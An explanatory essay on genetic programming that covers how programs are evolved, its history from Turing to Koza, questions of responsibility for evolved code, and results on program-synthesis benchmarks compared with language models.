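# Evolved software: genetic programming, auditing and the responsibility of its creators

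## What does it mean to evolve a program instead of writing it?

In ordinary programming, a person works out what the machine has to do and writes each statement that makes it do so. In evolutionary computation, the family of methods that improve candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, the person instead writes a stock of parts, a test, and a procedure that combines the parts at random, runs the test, and keeps varying whatever scores well. When the candidates are executable programs, the method is called genetic programming, or GP. The resulting code is often short and ordinary-looking, but nobody wrote it line by line.

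If a hand-written program causes harm, one can look for the faulty statement and ask who wrote it, but if a search produced the statement, it is unclear whether anybody had enough control over it to deserve the blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the programmer's new role as "creator of software organisms" and argued that such a creator cannot justly be held responsible for what the software does. Whether he is right depends a good deal on how much the programmer still decides, which depends on how the method works.

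### The loop

GP systems usually represent a program as a tree rather than as lines of text, as Koza and Poli explain in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*. For example, x² + 1 is written `(+ (* x x) 1)` in the programming language Lisp, which puts each operation before the things it operates on. The plus sign is the root of the tree. One branch leads to the multiplication sign, which has two leaves, x and x, and the other is the single leaf 1. Each operation or leaf counts as a node, so this program has five.

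Trees are useful because a computer can replace any branch with another and still have a program that runs. Random edits to the text of an ordinary program would mostly produce code that doesn't compile. For these replacements to be safe, every operation must accept any value that another operation might return. *Genetic Programming* (Koza, 1997) calls this requirement closure. Ordinary division violates it because dividing by zero is an error, so GP systems use a "protected" division that returns an agreed number when the divisor is zero.

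A run starts from a population of random programs. To build each one, the computer draws a symbol for the root. If the symbol is an operation, it draws another for each argument, and it continues until every branch ends in a leaf. Once a branch reaches a set depth, the computer may draw only leaves. Hardly any of these programs are good. In Koza and Poli's sample run, the target was x² + x + 1, and the four random programs amounted to x + 1, x² + 1, the constant 2 and x. Each program's error was the area between its curve and the target's from −1 to 1. The best program, x + 1, had an error of 0.67, and the worst, x, had an error of 2.67. All four were wrong, but selection could begin because some were less wrong than others.

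Next the computer runs every program and scores it with a fitness function, which may measure the error against known answers, the fuel that a controller burns, or the winnings of a game-playing program. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, point out that programs are data while the computer cuts and joins them, and code while it runs them to find out what they do.

Scores and chance then determine which programs become parents. In the common tournament method, the computer draws a few programs at random and picks the best of them. A good program therefore has better odds than a bad one, but Koza and Poli stress that the best program in the population may be passed over and a poor one may be selected. This keeps some variety in the population, and a population of near-copies would leave little to recombine.

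New programs come mostly from crossover, in which the computer picks a node in each of two parent programs and swaps the branches that start there. In mutation, the computer replaces a branch of one parent with a random new one. A small share of programs pass into the next generation unchanged. Some newer systems keep this loop but use a language model to vary the programs. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes one of them, FunSearch, in which the model's proposals replace random changes.

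The offspring replace the old population, which completes one generation, and the computer scores the new programs. The run stops when a program meets a stated standard or after a set number of generations, and the computer returns the best program it has found. People usually do nothing during the run, except perhaps decide when to stop it, and they could not follow the details anyway. *Galop* (Hill Roy and Kelly, 2026) reports runs with populations of 2.15 billion programs over 100 generations on a single graphics processor, in a median time of 2.23 hours. That makes roughly 200 billion candidates, counting survivors again in each generation.

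### One crossover, worked through

Suppose the task is to find a formula that gives 1, 1, 3 and 7 when x is −1, 0, 1 and 2. The formula is x² + x + 1, but the computer gets only the numbers. It builds programs from primitives, which here are the operations + and \*, the variable x and the constant 1. The fitness function adds up the absolute differences between a program's four outputs and the four right answers, so a perfect score is 0. Suppose selection has picked two programs, A and B, as parents.

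| Program | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | |
| Parent A: `(+ (* x x) 1)` | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Parent B: `(+ x (* x x))` | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| One child: `(+ (+ x (* x x)) 1)` | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Other child: `(* x x)` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Parent A lacks the term x, and parent B lacks the constant. Crossover happens to cut A at its multiplication sign and B at its root. All of B replaces `(* x x)` in A, which produces the target. The other child consists only of the piece cut from A. It is worse than either parent, and a later tournament would probably eliminate it.

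Each parent has five nodes, so there are 25 pairs of cutting points, and two of them give a perfect child (the other pair puts the whole of A where B had `(* x x)`). A uniform draw would succeed 8 percent of the time. Koza and Poli mention a common strategy of choosing an operation 90 percent of the time and any node otherwise, which raises the chance to about 44 percent for these two parents. Mutation could also have produced a perfect child, by deleting the leaf 1 from A and by chance growing `(+ x 1)` there.

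The problem is tiny. These four primitives allow 640 programs of seven nodes, and 20 of them equal x² + x + 1, so drawing from them at random would hit the target about once in 32 tries. Selection matters when there are far too many possible programs for random drawing to work, and a perfect result after one generation is then unlikely. Koza and Poli's sample run, which is just as contrived, also reaches a perfect result after one generation, and they call this atypical.

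### What a person must still supply

Nobody in this example wrote `(+ (+ x (* x x)) 1)`. Somebody did choose the four primitives, the four test points, the way of adding up errors and the point at which to stop. Koza sorts such choices into five preparatory steps, which the user has to complete before a run can begin:

1. the variables and constants, which GP researchers call terminals;
2. the functions, that is, the operations that may appear in a program;
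3. the fitness function;
4. the parameters of the run, such as the size of the population and the largest program allowed;
5. the stopping rule, together with the way of picking out the result.

Each of them limits what can evolve. Without the constant 1, for example, no program can match the polynomial exactly, because every program made from x, + and \* gives 0 at x = 0, where the right answer is 1. Whether adding protected division solves this depends on how it handles division by zero. In Koza and Poli's version, any division by zero returns 1, so x divided by x is 1 everywhere and programs can produce the missing constant. Koza mentions another version that returns 0, and with that one every program still gives 0 at x = 0.

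If the person keeps the constant but removes multiplication, only straight lines can evolve. No straight line has a total error below 4 at these four points. The run might end with 2x + 1, which scores as well as the two parents did.

The fitness function changes which programs count as good, but not which programs are possible. If it tests only x = −1 and x = 0, the one-node program `1` gets a perfect score, although it returns 1 at x = 2, where the person wanted 7. Testing at −1, 0, 1 and 2 is better, but still doesn't single out the formula x² + x + 1. If subtraction is one of the available functions, a program can compute x² + x + 1 plus the product (x + 1)x(x − 1)(x − 2). The program gets a perfect score because the product is zero at every test point, but at x = 3 it returns 37 instead of 13. In practice, according to Koza and Poli, people test such formulas at dozens or hundreds of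 points. This makes such accidents less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Parameters and stopping rules can also decide the outcome. The perfect child has seven nodes, so the computer would have to reject it under a limit of five, and no program of five nodes or fewer made from these primitives fits all four values. A rule that ends the run at a total error of 4 or less would return one of the parents before any crossover took place.

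People who use present-day systems still have to make the same decisions. Hill Roy and Kelly, whose system holds programs as lists of instructions rather than trees, allowed eight operations (the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine, "less than" and "greater than") and a pool of eight constants. They capped programs at 50 instructions, selected programs in tournaments of three and copied the best tenth of each generation unchanged into the next. Their system does not support loops, so no program with a loop could have evolved in it. They set the main mutation rate at 0.8, whereas Koza and Poli mention mutating about 1 percent of the population, which suggests how much such settings depend on judgment. A person who makes these decisions has a lot of control over what kinds of program can appear and what counts as success, but hardly any over which successful program the run will return.

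### Strings and programs

The genetic algorithm, which GP extends, uses the same loop on a different kind of candidate, usually a fixed-length string that encodes a solution. For the four values above, a person could decide beforehand that the answer has the form ax² + bx + c and let a genetic algorithm search for the three coefficients. A successful run would end with 1, 1, 1. In GP, the search must also find the form. The programs differ in length and in how their parts nest, so a run could produce either x(x + 1) + 1 or the equivalent version in the table.

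Matthias emphasizes this difference. In his example of a genetic algorithm, the computer evolves a string of left and right turns that leads to the exit of a maze. He observes that the designer there at least defines the alphabet and what its symbols mean, while with genetic programming the designer "loses even this minimal amount of control". This seems wrong as a description of GP. Choosing terminals and functions is choosing an alphabet and fixing its meaning, down to what happens when a program divides by zero, and those choices come first in Koza's list. In moving from strings to programs, the designer gives up control over length and arrangement. Matthias is more convincing when he adds that a layer of machine-generated code now stands between programmers and their product. In the maze example, the evolved object is a route that one can follow directly. A GP system would evolve a program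 that works out the route, and one would have to run or understand that program to know where it leads.

### Evolved before release, or evolving in use

A standard GP run ends by returning one program, which stays the same until somebody edits it. Software of this kind is evolved before release, so its evolution is over when people start to use it. The successful child in the table takes up less than a line, and anybody who doubts it can try it at x = 3 before relying on it.

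A program that evolves in use keeps changing after people start using it. To make the polynomial program evolve this way, one would drop the stopping rule, keep the population alive and take the test values from the place where the program works, instead of having a person choose them as in the original run. Suppose these values drift until they follow x² + 2x + 1. The right answers at the four points become 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the program that used to be perfect now has a total error of 4. Eventually another program replaces it, without anyone having tested the replacement first.

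Matthias's most vivid examples are machines that change in use. An elevator system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting. A robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Elevator systems like this one typically learn by neural networks and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), and the robot is a thought experiment about an advanced version of a toy that Sony was selling at the time, so neither example documents a failure of evolved software. Yet Matthias extends his conclusion to genetically evolved software in general, writing that its creator does not know the exact code and cannot check it for errors. Constant change would be a reason to believe this of a program that is evolving in use, but for a program evolved before release, the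 claim has to rest on the finished code being too hard to read or test.

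## Where did the idea come from, and what did each version leave to the programmer?

In Koza's version of genetic programming, people choose the parts and the test, and the computer varies whole programs. Earlier systems divided the work differently. Some varied single instructions, others varied numbers or strings, and one early proposal had a person judge every candidate. We can compare these systems by what the machine varied and what a person had to decide.

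### Turing's experimenter

The idea is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. Turing (1948) suggested in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. One was "genetical or evolutionary search", which looks for a combination of genes using survival value as the criterion. The report was not published until 1968, so it probably had little influence on the first experiments.

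In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. Since nobody could expect the first child machine to be a good one, an experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

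In this scheme a person examines each machine, so there is no computed fitness function. Turing thought this an advantage, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure merit and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for random mutations, because if he can trace a weakness to its cause, he can probably think of a change that would fix it. In this version the person designs the first candidate, teaches it, judges it and may also propose the next change.

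Turing also remarked that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, whereas in ordinary computing one tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He was describing a machine's education rather than its evolution, but the remark applies equally well to evolved code, and it anticipates Matthias's argument by half a century. Turing used the teacher's ignorance to answer the objection that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Unlike Matthias, he did not infer that the teacher had lost control, and he noted that the teacher may still be able to predict the machine's behavior to some extent.

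### Friedberg's learning machine

Eight years later, Friedberg, a young researcher at IBM, tried something similar on actual programs. He wanted machines to learn tasks without being given precise methods. His experiment ran on an IBM 704, a large scientific computer of the time, and had three parts. "Herman" was a very simple simulated computer whose program always consisted of 64 instructions of 14 bits each. The "Teacher" ran Herman's program many times with different inputs and checked whether the right answer ended up in the right place. The "Learner" altered the program, using only the Teacher's reports of success and failure.

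Friedberg designed Herman so that every string of 14 bits was a valid instruction, a precaution much like the closure that Koza later required.

For each of the 64 locations, the Learner kept two instructions, one in use and one in reserve. Whenever a trial succeeded, it credited the instructions in use. It swapped in a reserve instruction if that one had the better record, and occasionally replaced one of the two with a random instruction. The system had no population of programs and no crossover. Two instructions at each of 64 locations allow 2⁶⁴ programs, or about 18 billion billion, and Friedberg hoped the scores would help find a good one without an exhaustive search.

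Friedberg claimed only limited success. In *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), Howard Campaigne put the number of errors before the first successful trial at several hundred thousand, on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could imagine. Campaigne added that a task combining two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million computer hours (about 114 years).

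Campaigne's estimate comes from multiplying probabilities. Suppose one random program in 300,000 does half of a job, and one in 300,000 does the other half. If the two are independent, only about one program in 90 billion does both. A search needs about that many tries only if nothing rewards a program for doing half of the job. If it could find one half, keep it and then look for the other, it would need about 600,000. Much of what later researchers added to the method can be seen as an attempt to reduce the number of tries in this way.

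*A General Compiler Capable of Learning*, Arnold's master's thesis from about the same time, proposed a compiler (a program that translates programs into machine code) that would form random programs and test them for acceptability. By Campaigne's arithmetic, such a compiler would have been hopeless for all but the shortest programs unless it could keep partial successes.

The best-known criticism came in Minsky's 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Minsky granted that Friedberg's machine had learned to solve some extremely simple problems, such as computing the AND of two bits, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and otherwise 0. But the machine took about 1,000 times longer than it would have taken to draw complete programs at random until one worked.

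A learning procedure can do worse than no learning at all, partly because a small change to a program usually either leaves its performance unchanged or alters it drastically. Minsky called this the "mesa phenomenon", after flat-topped hills. For example, if the Learner replaces an instruction that the program never reaches, the next trial repeats the last one, whereas a fresh random program would test something new.

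Minsky thought the deeper problem was assigning credit. Suppose a program has to store a bit and read it back. At one location the choices are "store it in cell 5" and "store it in cell 6", and at the next they are "read cell 5" and "read cell 6". Two of the four combinations work. But each instruction belongs to one combination that works and one that fails, so if the Learner tried all combinations equally often, it would give all four instructions the same score. The scores wouldn't show which instructions go together. Minsky concluded that credit for a working program has to go to functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines.

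In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) reported a second round of experiments, in which they changed how the machine generated and scored programs. According to Minsky, these changes, along with some "priming" with useful instructions at the start, left the system performing only a little worse than chance. The team also compared runs with and without the scoring of instructions, and concluded that scoring can aid learning. Minsky disagreed, arguing that the improvements had only made the random steps larger, which would bring the results closer to pure chance.

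These positions are easier to reconcile than Minsky's tone suggests. Scoring may help a machine do better than the same machine without scoring, even if both do worse than drawing programs at random. But Minsky's comparison with random drawing matters more to anyone who wants a usable method.

Friedberg and colleagues did better when they split a problem into parts and tackled them in order of difficulty. Minsky called this a real success, but pointed out that the demonstration used no reinforcement. The project improved as people told the machine more about where to start and how to divide the work.

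John McCarthy, who had designed Lisp, later blamed the representation. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he observed that programs can represent any behavior, but that a small conceptual change in behavior is seldom a small change in machine code. He thought it might be worth trying something closer to genetic evolution, in which the system would copy subroutines and modify some of the copies, though he doubted that even this would work without further conditions. If McCarthy and Minsky were right, people would have to find something better than single instructions for the system to vary.

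### Finite-state machines, shapes and strings

Lawrence Fogel, an engineer who began to work on simulated evolution around 1960, evolved finite-state machines instead of computer code. Such a machine is always in one of a limited number of states. A table specifies which symbol it outputs and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol it reads. Fogel allowed five kinds of mutation: adding a state, deleting one, changing the starting state, changing an output symbol and changing a transition. He used no crossover. Because he scored each machine as a whole, he did not have to divide credit among its parts.

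Each machine read the sequence of symbols observed so far, guessing the next symbol at each step, and the computer scored the guesses. After some rounds of mutation and selection, the best machine predicted a symbol that had not yet appeared. When that symbol arrived, the computer added it to the record and evolution resumed. So one of the earliest successful systems kept evolving while in use, although a person had fixed the alphabet, the kinds of mutation and the score for a correct guess.

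The choice of payoff had a large effect on which machines evolved. Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh described one experiment in a 1966 book in which the sequence recorded whether each successive whole number is prime. The computer ended up with a machine that always predicted "not prime". Only 168 of the first 1,000 numbers are prime, so this prediction is right for 83 percent of them, and it becomes more accurate as the numbers grow. When the experimenters gave more credit for correctly predicting primes, more elaborate machines evolved.

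At about the same time in Berlin, two engineering students, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, applied mutation and selection to physical objects. In 1964, Rechenberg put a plate with five hinges in a wind tunnel. Each hinge had 51 possible positions, which allowed about 345 million shapes. For each trial, he changed the angles slightly at random, setting the hinges by hand, then measured the drag and kept the new shape if it reduced the drag. Within a few hundred trials the plate was almost flat, as engineers would have predicted. Schwefel later built a nozzle from interchangeable rings and raised its efficiency from 55 to nearly 80 percent. The final shape had a series of bulges that a designer would have been unlikely to think of.

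Their method, the evolution strategy, varied an object's measurements and left its structure to people. No mutation could add a sixth hinge to the plate, for example. But Rechenberg and Schwefel gradually let the procedure decide how large the mutations should be. Rechenberg's rule enlarged the mutations if more than one in five succeeded and reduced them if fewer did. In later versions, each candidate carried its own mutation step sizes, which evolved along with the measurements.

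John Holland, at the University of Michigan, set out the theory of genetic algorithms in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975). His main addition was crossover within a population of strings. Crossover can combine pieces that have already done well in different candidates, so in principle it addresses both Campaigne's multiplication and Minsky's problem of credit. A group of symbols that raises the fitness of the strings containing it will spread, even if no one identifies the group or scores it separately.

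Holland expressed this in an inequality. Let m be the number of strings in the population that contain a certain pattern, f their average fitness and F the average fitness of the whole population. Let L be the length of a string, d the distance between the outermost symbols of the pattern, and p the probability that a string undergoes crossover at a single random point. If each string's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, and if one ignores mutation, the expected number of strings with the pattern in the next generation is at least

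m × (f / F) × (1 − p × d / (L − 1)).

A population of ten-symbol strings might contain ten copies of a pattern whose average fitness is 1.5 times that of the population, with crossover certain to occur. If the pattern consists of two neighboring symbols, d is 1 and the expected number of copies rises to at least 13.3. If the same two symbols stand at opposite ends of the string, d is 9 and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, because every cut separates them. The person who lays out the string therefore affects which combinations can spread. The inequality covers only one generation, and researchers have long disputed how much it explains about whole runs, but it shows that the choice of notation can decide whether evolution makes progress.

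### From rules to programs

A fixed-length string is an awkward way to represent a program, because nobody knows in advance how long the program will be. In 1980 Stephen Smith used a genetic algorithm to evolve lists of rules of varying length, including rules for playing poker. A year later Richard Forsyth presented BEAGLE, which evolved tree-shaped logical expressions as rules for classifying cases in a database. The computer discarded rules that fitted the data badly and replaced them with mutated copies of better rules or combinations of two better rules.

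Forsyth tried using BEAGLE to predict whether heart patients would survive, to distinguish sprinters from long-distance runners among Olympic finalists by their physique, and to predict whether football matches would be draws. He judged it better than a standard statistical method. The user supplied the records, the variables in them and the correct classifications from which the system learned. This was much less work than writing the rules, but someone still had to decide what to record about each heart patient.

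Nichael Cramer came closer to ordinary programming in 1985, when he evolved programs in a small language of his own, with operations such as setting a variable to zero, adding 1 to it and repeating a statement a given number of times. He first encoded programs as strings of integers, then turned to trees, because a branch keeps its meaning better when crossover moves it to another program. His test task was multiplication, which the language has no operation for. One solution is `(LOOP x (LOOP y (INC z)))`. If z starts at zero, this adds 1 to it y times and repeats that x times, so for 3 and 4 the result is 12.

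To find a program that multiplied, Cramer gave some credit to programs that changed the output variable at all, more to those whose output depended on an input, and more again if an input was a factor of the output. Only exact multiplication earned full credit. These graded scores dealt with Campaigne's problem, but designing them requires knowing a good deal about multiplication. His language also made the search easier, because the number of times a loop runs is fixed when it begins, so every program ends.

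Koza, who knew Holland from his studies at Michigan, applied for a patent on his method in 1988 and published *Genetic Programming* in 1992. Cramer had already used trees and exchanged branches between them. Koza mainly made the method more general. Cramer had one small language and one main problem, whereas Koza let users supply whatever functions and variables suited their problem and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

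Two problems from the book show how this worked. In the 11-multiplexer, three of the eleven input bits encode a number that identifies one of the other eight, and the program has to return that bit's value. The primitives are the eleven inputs and the logical functions AND, OR, NOT and IF. The score is the number of right answers over all 2,048 possible inputs. In the artificial ant problem, the program steers a simulated ant along a broken trail with 89 pieces of food. The primitives are moves, turns and a test for food directly ahead, and the score is the amount of food the ant eats within a time limit. Koza used the same evolutionary loop for both problems, but the multiplexer primitives would have been of little use in the ant problem.

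The book runs to more than 800 pages, and Koza also issued a video. Programmers know that a misplaced comma can stop a program from running, so the claim that random recombination could produce working code sounded absurd. A single success would not have helped much, since readers could suspect that Koza had fitted the method to the problem. He and his team had published solutions to 81 problems over the preceding five years, but in scattered publications. By collecting such results in one long book, he hoped to persuade people that very different problems could all be restated as searches for a program, and that one method could solve them. He also kept mutation to a minimum so that nobody could easily attribute the results to random search.

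The book founded a field, which has had its own conferences since 1996 and whose bibliography now has more than 16,000 entries. But in the title of a 1995 paper, Kevin Lang claimed that hill climbing "beats genetic search" on one of Koza's own problems, the design of Boolean circuits, a comparison Koza disputed. A hill climber keeps a single candidate, changes it, and retains the change if the result is no worse, so it needs neither a population nor crossover.

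William Langdon and Riccardo Poli then examined the ant problem in *Why Ants Are Hard* (1998). They found that the published results of genetic programming and hill climbing were not much better than random search. Minsky had demanded this comparison of Friedberg. Poli was not a hostile outsider, since he later wrote the tutorial with Koza. The finding concerns one benchmark and does not show that evolution is useless in general, but it does weaken the argument from variety. Solving 81 problems proves that a method is widely applicable, but not how much of each success came from evolution rather than from well-chosen primitives.

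### Did the human role shrink or move?

| Year | System | What was varied | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing's child machine (a proposal) | The structure of a learning machine | The first design, the teaching, the judgment of each machine, and some of the changes |
| 1958–59 | Friedberg's learning machine | Single instructions in a program of 64 | The instruction set, the task, the test and the scoring rule; later also useful first instructions and a division of the problem |
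| 1960s | Fogel's finite-state machines | States, transitions and outputs | The alphabet, the data, the kinds of mutation and the payoff for predictions |
| From 1964 | Evolution strategies | Measurements, and later the size of mutations | The plan of the object and a way to measure its performance |
| 1975 | Holland's genetic algorithms | Strings, usually of fixed length | The meaning and order of the symbols, and the fitness function |
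| 1981 | Forsyth's BEAGLE | Logical rules in the form of trees | The variables and correctly classified cases |
| 1985 | Cramer's tree programs | Programs in a small special language | The language and a graded score |
| 1988–92 | Koza's genetic programming | Programs made from parts chosen by the user | Primitives and a fitness function for each problem, the settings and a stopping rule |

Friedberg had already left the writing of solutions to the machine in 1958, so the programmer's part in that task did not decline gradually. Some other decisions passed to the machine over the years. Friedberg fixed the length of the program and Rechenberg the number of hinges, whereas Fogel, Cramer and Koza let the size and arrangement of the solution vary. Koza later extended this to subroutines. At first the user had to specify how many subroutines a program should have, but Koza then introduced operations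 that create, copy and delete them during the run.

Later methods left the programmer more work in choosing a representation. Friedberg's machine, Herman, used the same instruction set for every task, so in the original experiment he needed little more than a new test when he changed the problem. A user of Koza's method also chooses new primitives, and may have to design a score that gives credit for partial solutions. Herman was given less information about the particular problem than almost any of its successors, and it performed worse than chance.

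Minsky's survey contains a reason to expect this. He wrote that a trainer need not know how to solve a problem and only has to detect success, failure or improvement. But he also argued that telling better candidates from worse ones is not enough to improve on trying every possibility. The search also needs some structure that connects good candidates with others worth trying next. Holland's ordering of symbols, Cramer's trees and Koza's choice of functions all provide such structure. A machine might acquire some of it from its earlier results, as Minsky hoped, but in the systems in the table most of it came from people.

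So the human role mostly shifted to an earlier stage. Turing's experimenter looked at every child machine and could reject one for a fault he had not anticipated. Koza's user makes nearly all the decisions before the run begins, and the computer then applies them to thousands of programs that nobody looks at. A fault the user did not foresee doesn't lower a program's score, so it can survive to the end of the run, when somebody may or may not examine the result.

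## Has evolved software replaced designed software?

Evolution has not become a common way to write software, though around the turn of the century some researchers expected it to take over most programming. It has produced antennas, circuits and formulas that rival the work of specialists, and it has sped up some existing programs.

### The complexity ceiling

In *The Meaning of Code* (2003), the computer scientist Peter Bentley argued that hand-written software had hit a "complexity ceiling". A large program has so many subroutines, modules, files and variables, interacting in so many ways, that even a huge team of well-trained people can't tell how it all works, or whether it does. Companies therefore release programs with errors and correct them later. Bentley thought the only options were to make software simpler or find a different way to produce it.

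Bentley found a different approach in biology. Evolution produced very complex living things without anyone having to understand them, and he could see no limit to complexity in nature. He expected evolutionary algorithms to become "tomorrow's computer programmers". People would tell the computer the problem, and it would evolve the solution.

Bentley immediately added that this would happen only when people understood how to make the algorithms work properly. He admitted that evolutionary algorithms had not yet got past the ceiling either. To go further, he thought, people would have to guide evolution themselves or give up the separation of hardware and software. A cell has no such separation, because its DNA is a physical molecule that works only in the right surroundings.

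He also overlooks the fitness function. Evolution may remove the need to understand a program while writing it, but somebody still has to define what counts as a good program. For a large application, that means specifying the right result in every situation that matters. If a program has too many interactions for anyone to follow, listing their right outcomes will be hard too. Biological evolution doesn't have this difficulty because it doesn't have to produce a particular organism.

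### Antennas, circuits and patents

Bentley had some reason for optimism, because companies were already using evolutionary methods. Lemley's *Discover* magazine article *Machines that Think* described a Scottish whisky producer that had to move 20,000 barrels a week from 49 warehouses to its bottling factories. Five full-time employees used to draw up the plan. With a genetic algorithm, one person could do it, and cask handling became nearly twice as efficient. But only the weekly plan was evolved, by ordinary software that people had written.

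The same is true of the best-known success, the antenna that Jason Lohn and his colleagues at NASA evolved for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in March 2006. It looks like a bent paper clip. The computer varied the lengths and angles of the wire and used a simulator to score the radio signal that each shape would produce. When the team tested an early design on a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached an efficiency of 93 percent, compared with 38 percent for a pair of conventional ones. When NASA then changed the planned orbit, the antenna no longer met the requirements, and the team evolved a new one in about a month.

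Koza used patents as an outside standard, because an evolved circuit that does the same job as a patented one matches something that a patent office once judged to be new and not obvious. One of his runs produced a filter that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones, with the ladder-like layout that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917. By 2003 Koza and his colleagues had counted 21 evolved results that infringed earlier patents or duplicated what the patented inventions did, and two more that they considered patentable. In 2010 he listed 76 results by various researchers that he called "human-competitive".

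These results are impressive, but we can't tell from a list of successes how many attempts failed. Koza's circuits also depended on existing engineering knowledge. People supplied the component types and a simulator that could predict the behavior of any circuit built from them, so each candidate could be scored reliably without being built.

Since 2004 the field has given annual awards for such work, known as the Humies. Spector, in *Evolution of Expressive Programs*, lists the eight criteria for a human-competitive result:

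1. it was patented in the past, improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent today;
2. it equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new;
3. it equals or beats a result in an archive kept by an international panel of experts;
4. it is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of its mechanical origin;
5. it equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem whose solutions have steadily improved;
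6. it equals or beats something that counted as an achievement when it was first discovered;
7. it solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field;
8. it holds its own or wins in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

Most of these criteria compare the result with an existing human achievement, which makes them more demanding than a researcher's own claim of success. The seventh leaves more to the judges' discretion. According to the Humies' *Call For Entries* for 2026, the judges include leading researchers in evolutionary computation, including Spector. None of the criteria requires the result to be a program.

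Spector and his colleagues won the gold medal in 2008 for a result in pure mathematics. They used GP to find expressions with special properties in finite algebras, systems of operations on a finite set of elements, such as AND, OR and NOT on 0 and 1. Earlier methods searched exhaustively or produced enormous expressions. The team reported beating every earlier method by several orders of magnitude in either search time or the size of the expression. This is GP in the strict sense, because the evolved expressions can be executed, but they are formulas rather than applications.

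In 2020 Spector and Michael O'Neill, another leading GP researcher, argued that most of the field's success and attention had not concerned automatic programming, although this was one of its stated objectives. They called automatic programming the open issue and urged their colleagues to return to it. Both had spent much of their careers on GP, so the criticism doesn't come from hostile outsiders. It also fits the record of prizes, which went largely to designs and formulas.

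### Editing programs that people wrote

Evolution has had more practical effect on software in a modest form called genetic improvement. The computer starts with a working program and deletes, copies or replaces pieces of its code. It then tests whether the edited version still gives the right results and selects for some other quality, usually speed. Programmers largely avoid having to specify what the new version should produce, because they can compare its outputs with those of the original.

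An evolved version of BarraCUDA, an open-source program that matches short pieces of DNA to their places in a reference genome, went into general use. In 2017 William Langdon and Brian Lam reported that it ran up to three times as fast as the previous version on some data. By then the project had adopted it, and users had been downloading it for more than a year. Evolution made the program faster, but its purpose, structure and method came from people.

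Related methods, the best known being GenProg, search for edits that repair bugs. *Automated Program Repair* (2019) says that automatic repair is beginning to be used in certain constrained domains, and mentions a Facebook tool that suggests fixes for Android applications. Not all such tools use evolution. In a 2017 talk, *GI++ == Focused Auto Programming?*, Feldt contrasted the usual story of "ever-expanding success" in applying search methods to software engineering with a contrarian view, "not quite there yet".

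### Programming exercises

Genetic improvement can't show whether evolution can write programs from scratch. For a long time GP researchers had no good way to measure this, because their usual test problems were toys or belonged to narrow domains. Helmuth and Spector (2015) therefore collected 29 exercises from introductory programming courses in *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*, now known as PSB1. One exercise is to write a program that counts the vowels in a string. Their system, PushGP, evolves programs in Push, a language in which almost any sequence of instructions will run.

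A problem counts as solved if at least one run in 100 produces a correct program. By this generous standard, PushGP solved 22 of the 29 problems in 2015. Helmuth and Spector put the current total at 26 in *Volume 19, Issue 1* (2026) of SIGEvolution, the newsletter of the evolutionary computation community.

*PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) introduced 25 harder problems from coding websites and college courses because PSB1 was becoming too easy. Each run gets 200 example inputs with their correct outputs. To solve a problem, a program must produce all 200 outputs and then pass 2,000 unseen tests. PushGP solved 13 problems, but it solved eight of those in fewer than ten out of 100 runs. On the Bouncing Balls problem, two evolved programs passed every training example, but both failed the unseen tests.

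PSB2 problems are still small. After automatic simplification, the shortest solutions had between 9 and 33 instructions. People also supplied parts of the answer. In Fizz Buzz, the program must return "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the number itself. PushGP got these three words and the numbers 0, 3 and 5 as ready-made constants, along with a large set of general instructions. The examples came from a reference implementation, so somebody had already written a program that produced the right answers for each benchmark problem, whereas a user who needs a new program doesn't have one.

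*Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021) compared GP with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on a language model. Copilot solved 24 PSB1 problems, while the best GP approaches had solved 25. However, Copilot received a description of each task in English, while the GP systems received only examples.

In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) made the comparison fairer. They ran PushGP 100 times on each PSB2 problem and queried OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times with each of three prompts: one with the examples, one with a description, and one with both.

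| Benchmark | System | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| PSB1 (29 problems) | PushGP, 2015 | 22 |
| | GitHub Copilot, 2021 | 24 |
| | GP, total by 2026 | 26 |
| PSB2 (25 problems) | PushGP, 2021 | 13 |
| | PushGP, 2025 | 17 |
| | GPT-4o with examples, 2025 | 15 |
| | GPT-4o with a description, 2025 | 13 |
| | GPT-4o with both, 2025 | 18 |
| | PushGP or GPT-4o with both, 2025 | 23 |

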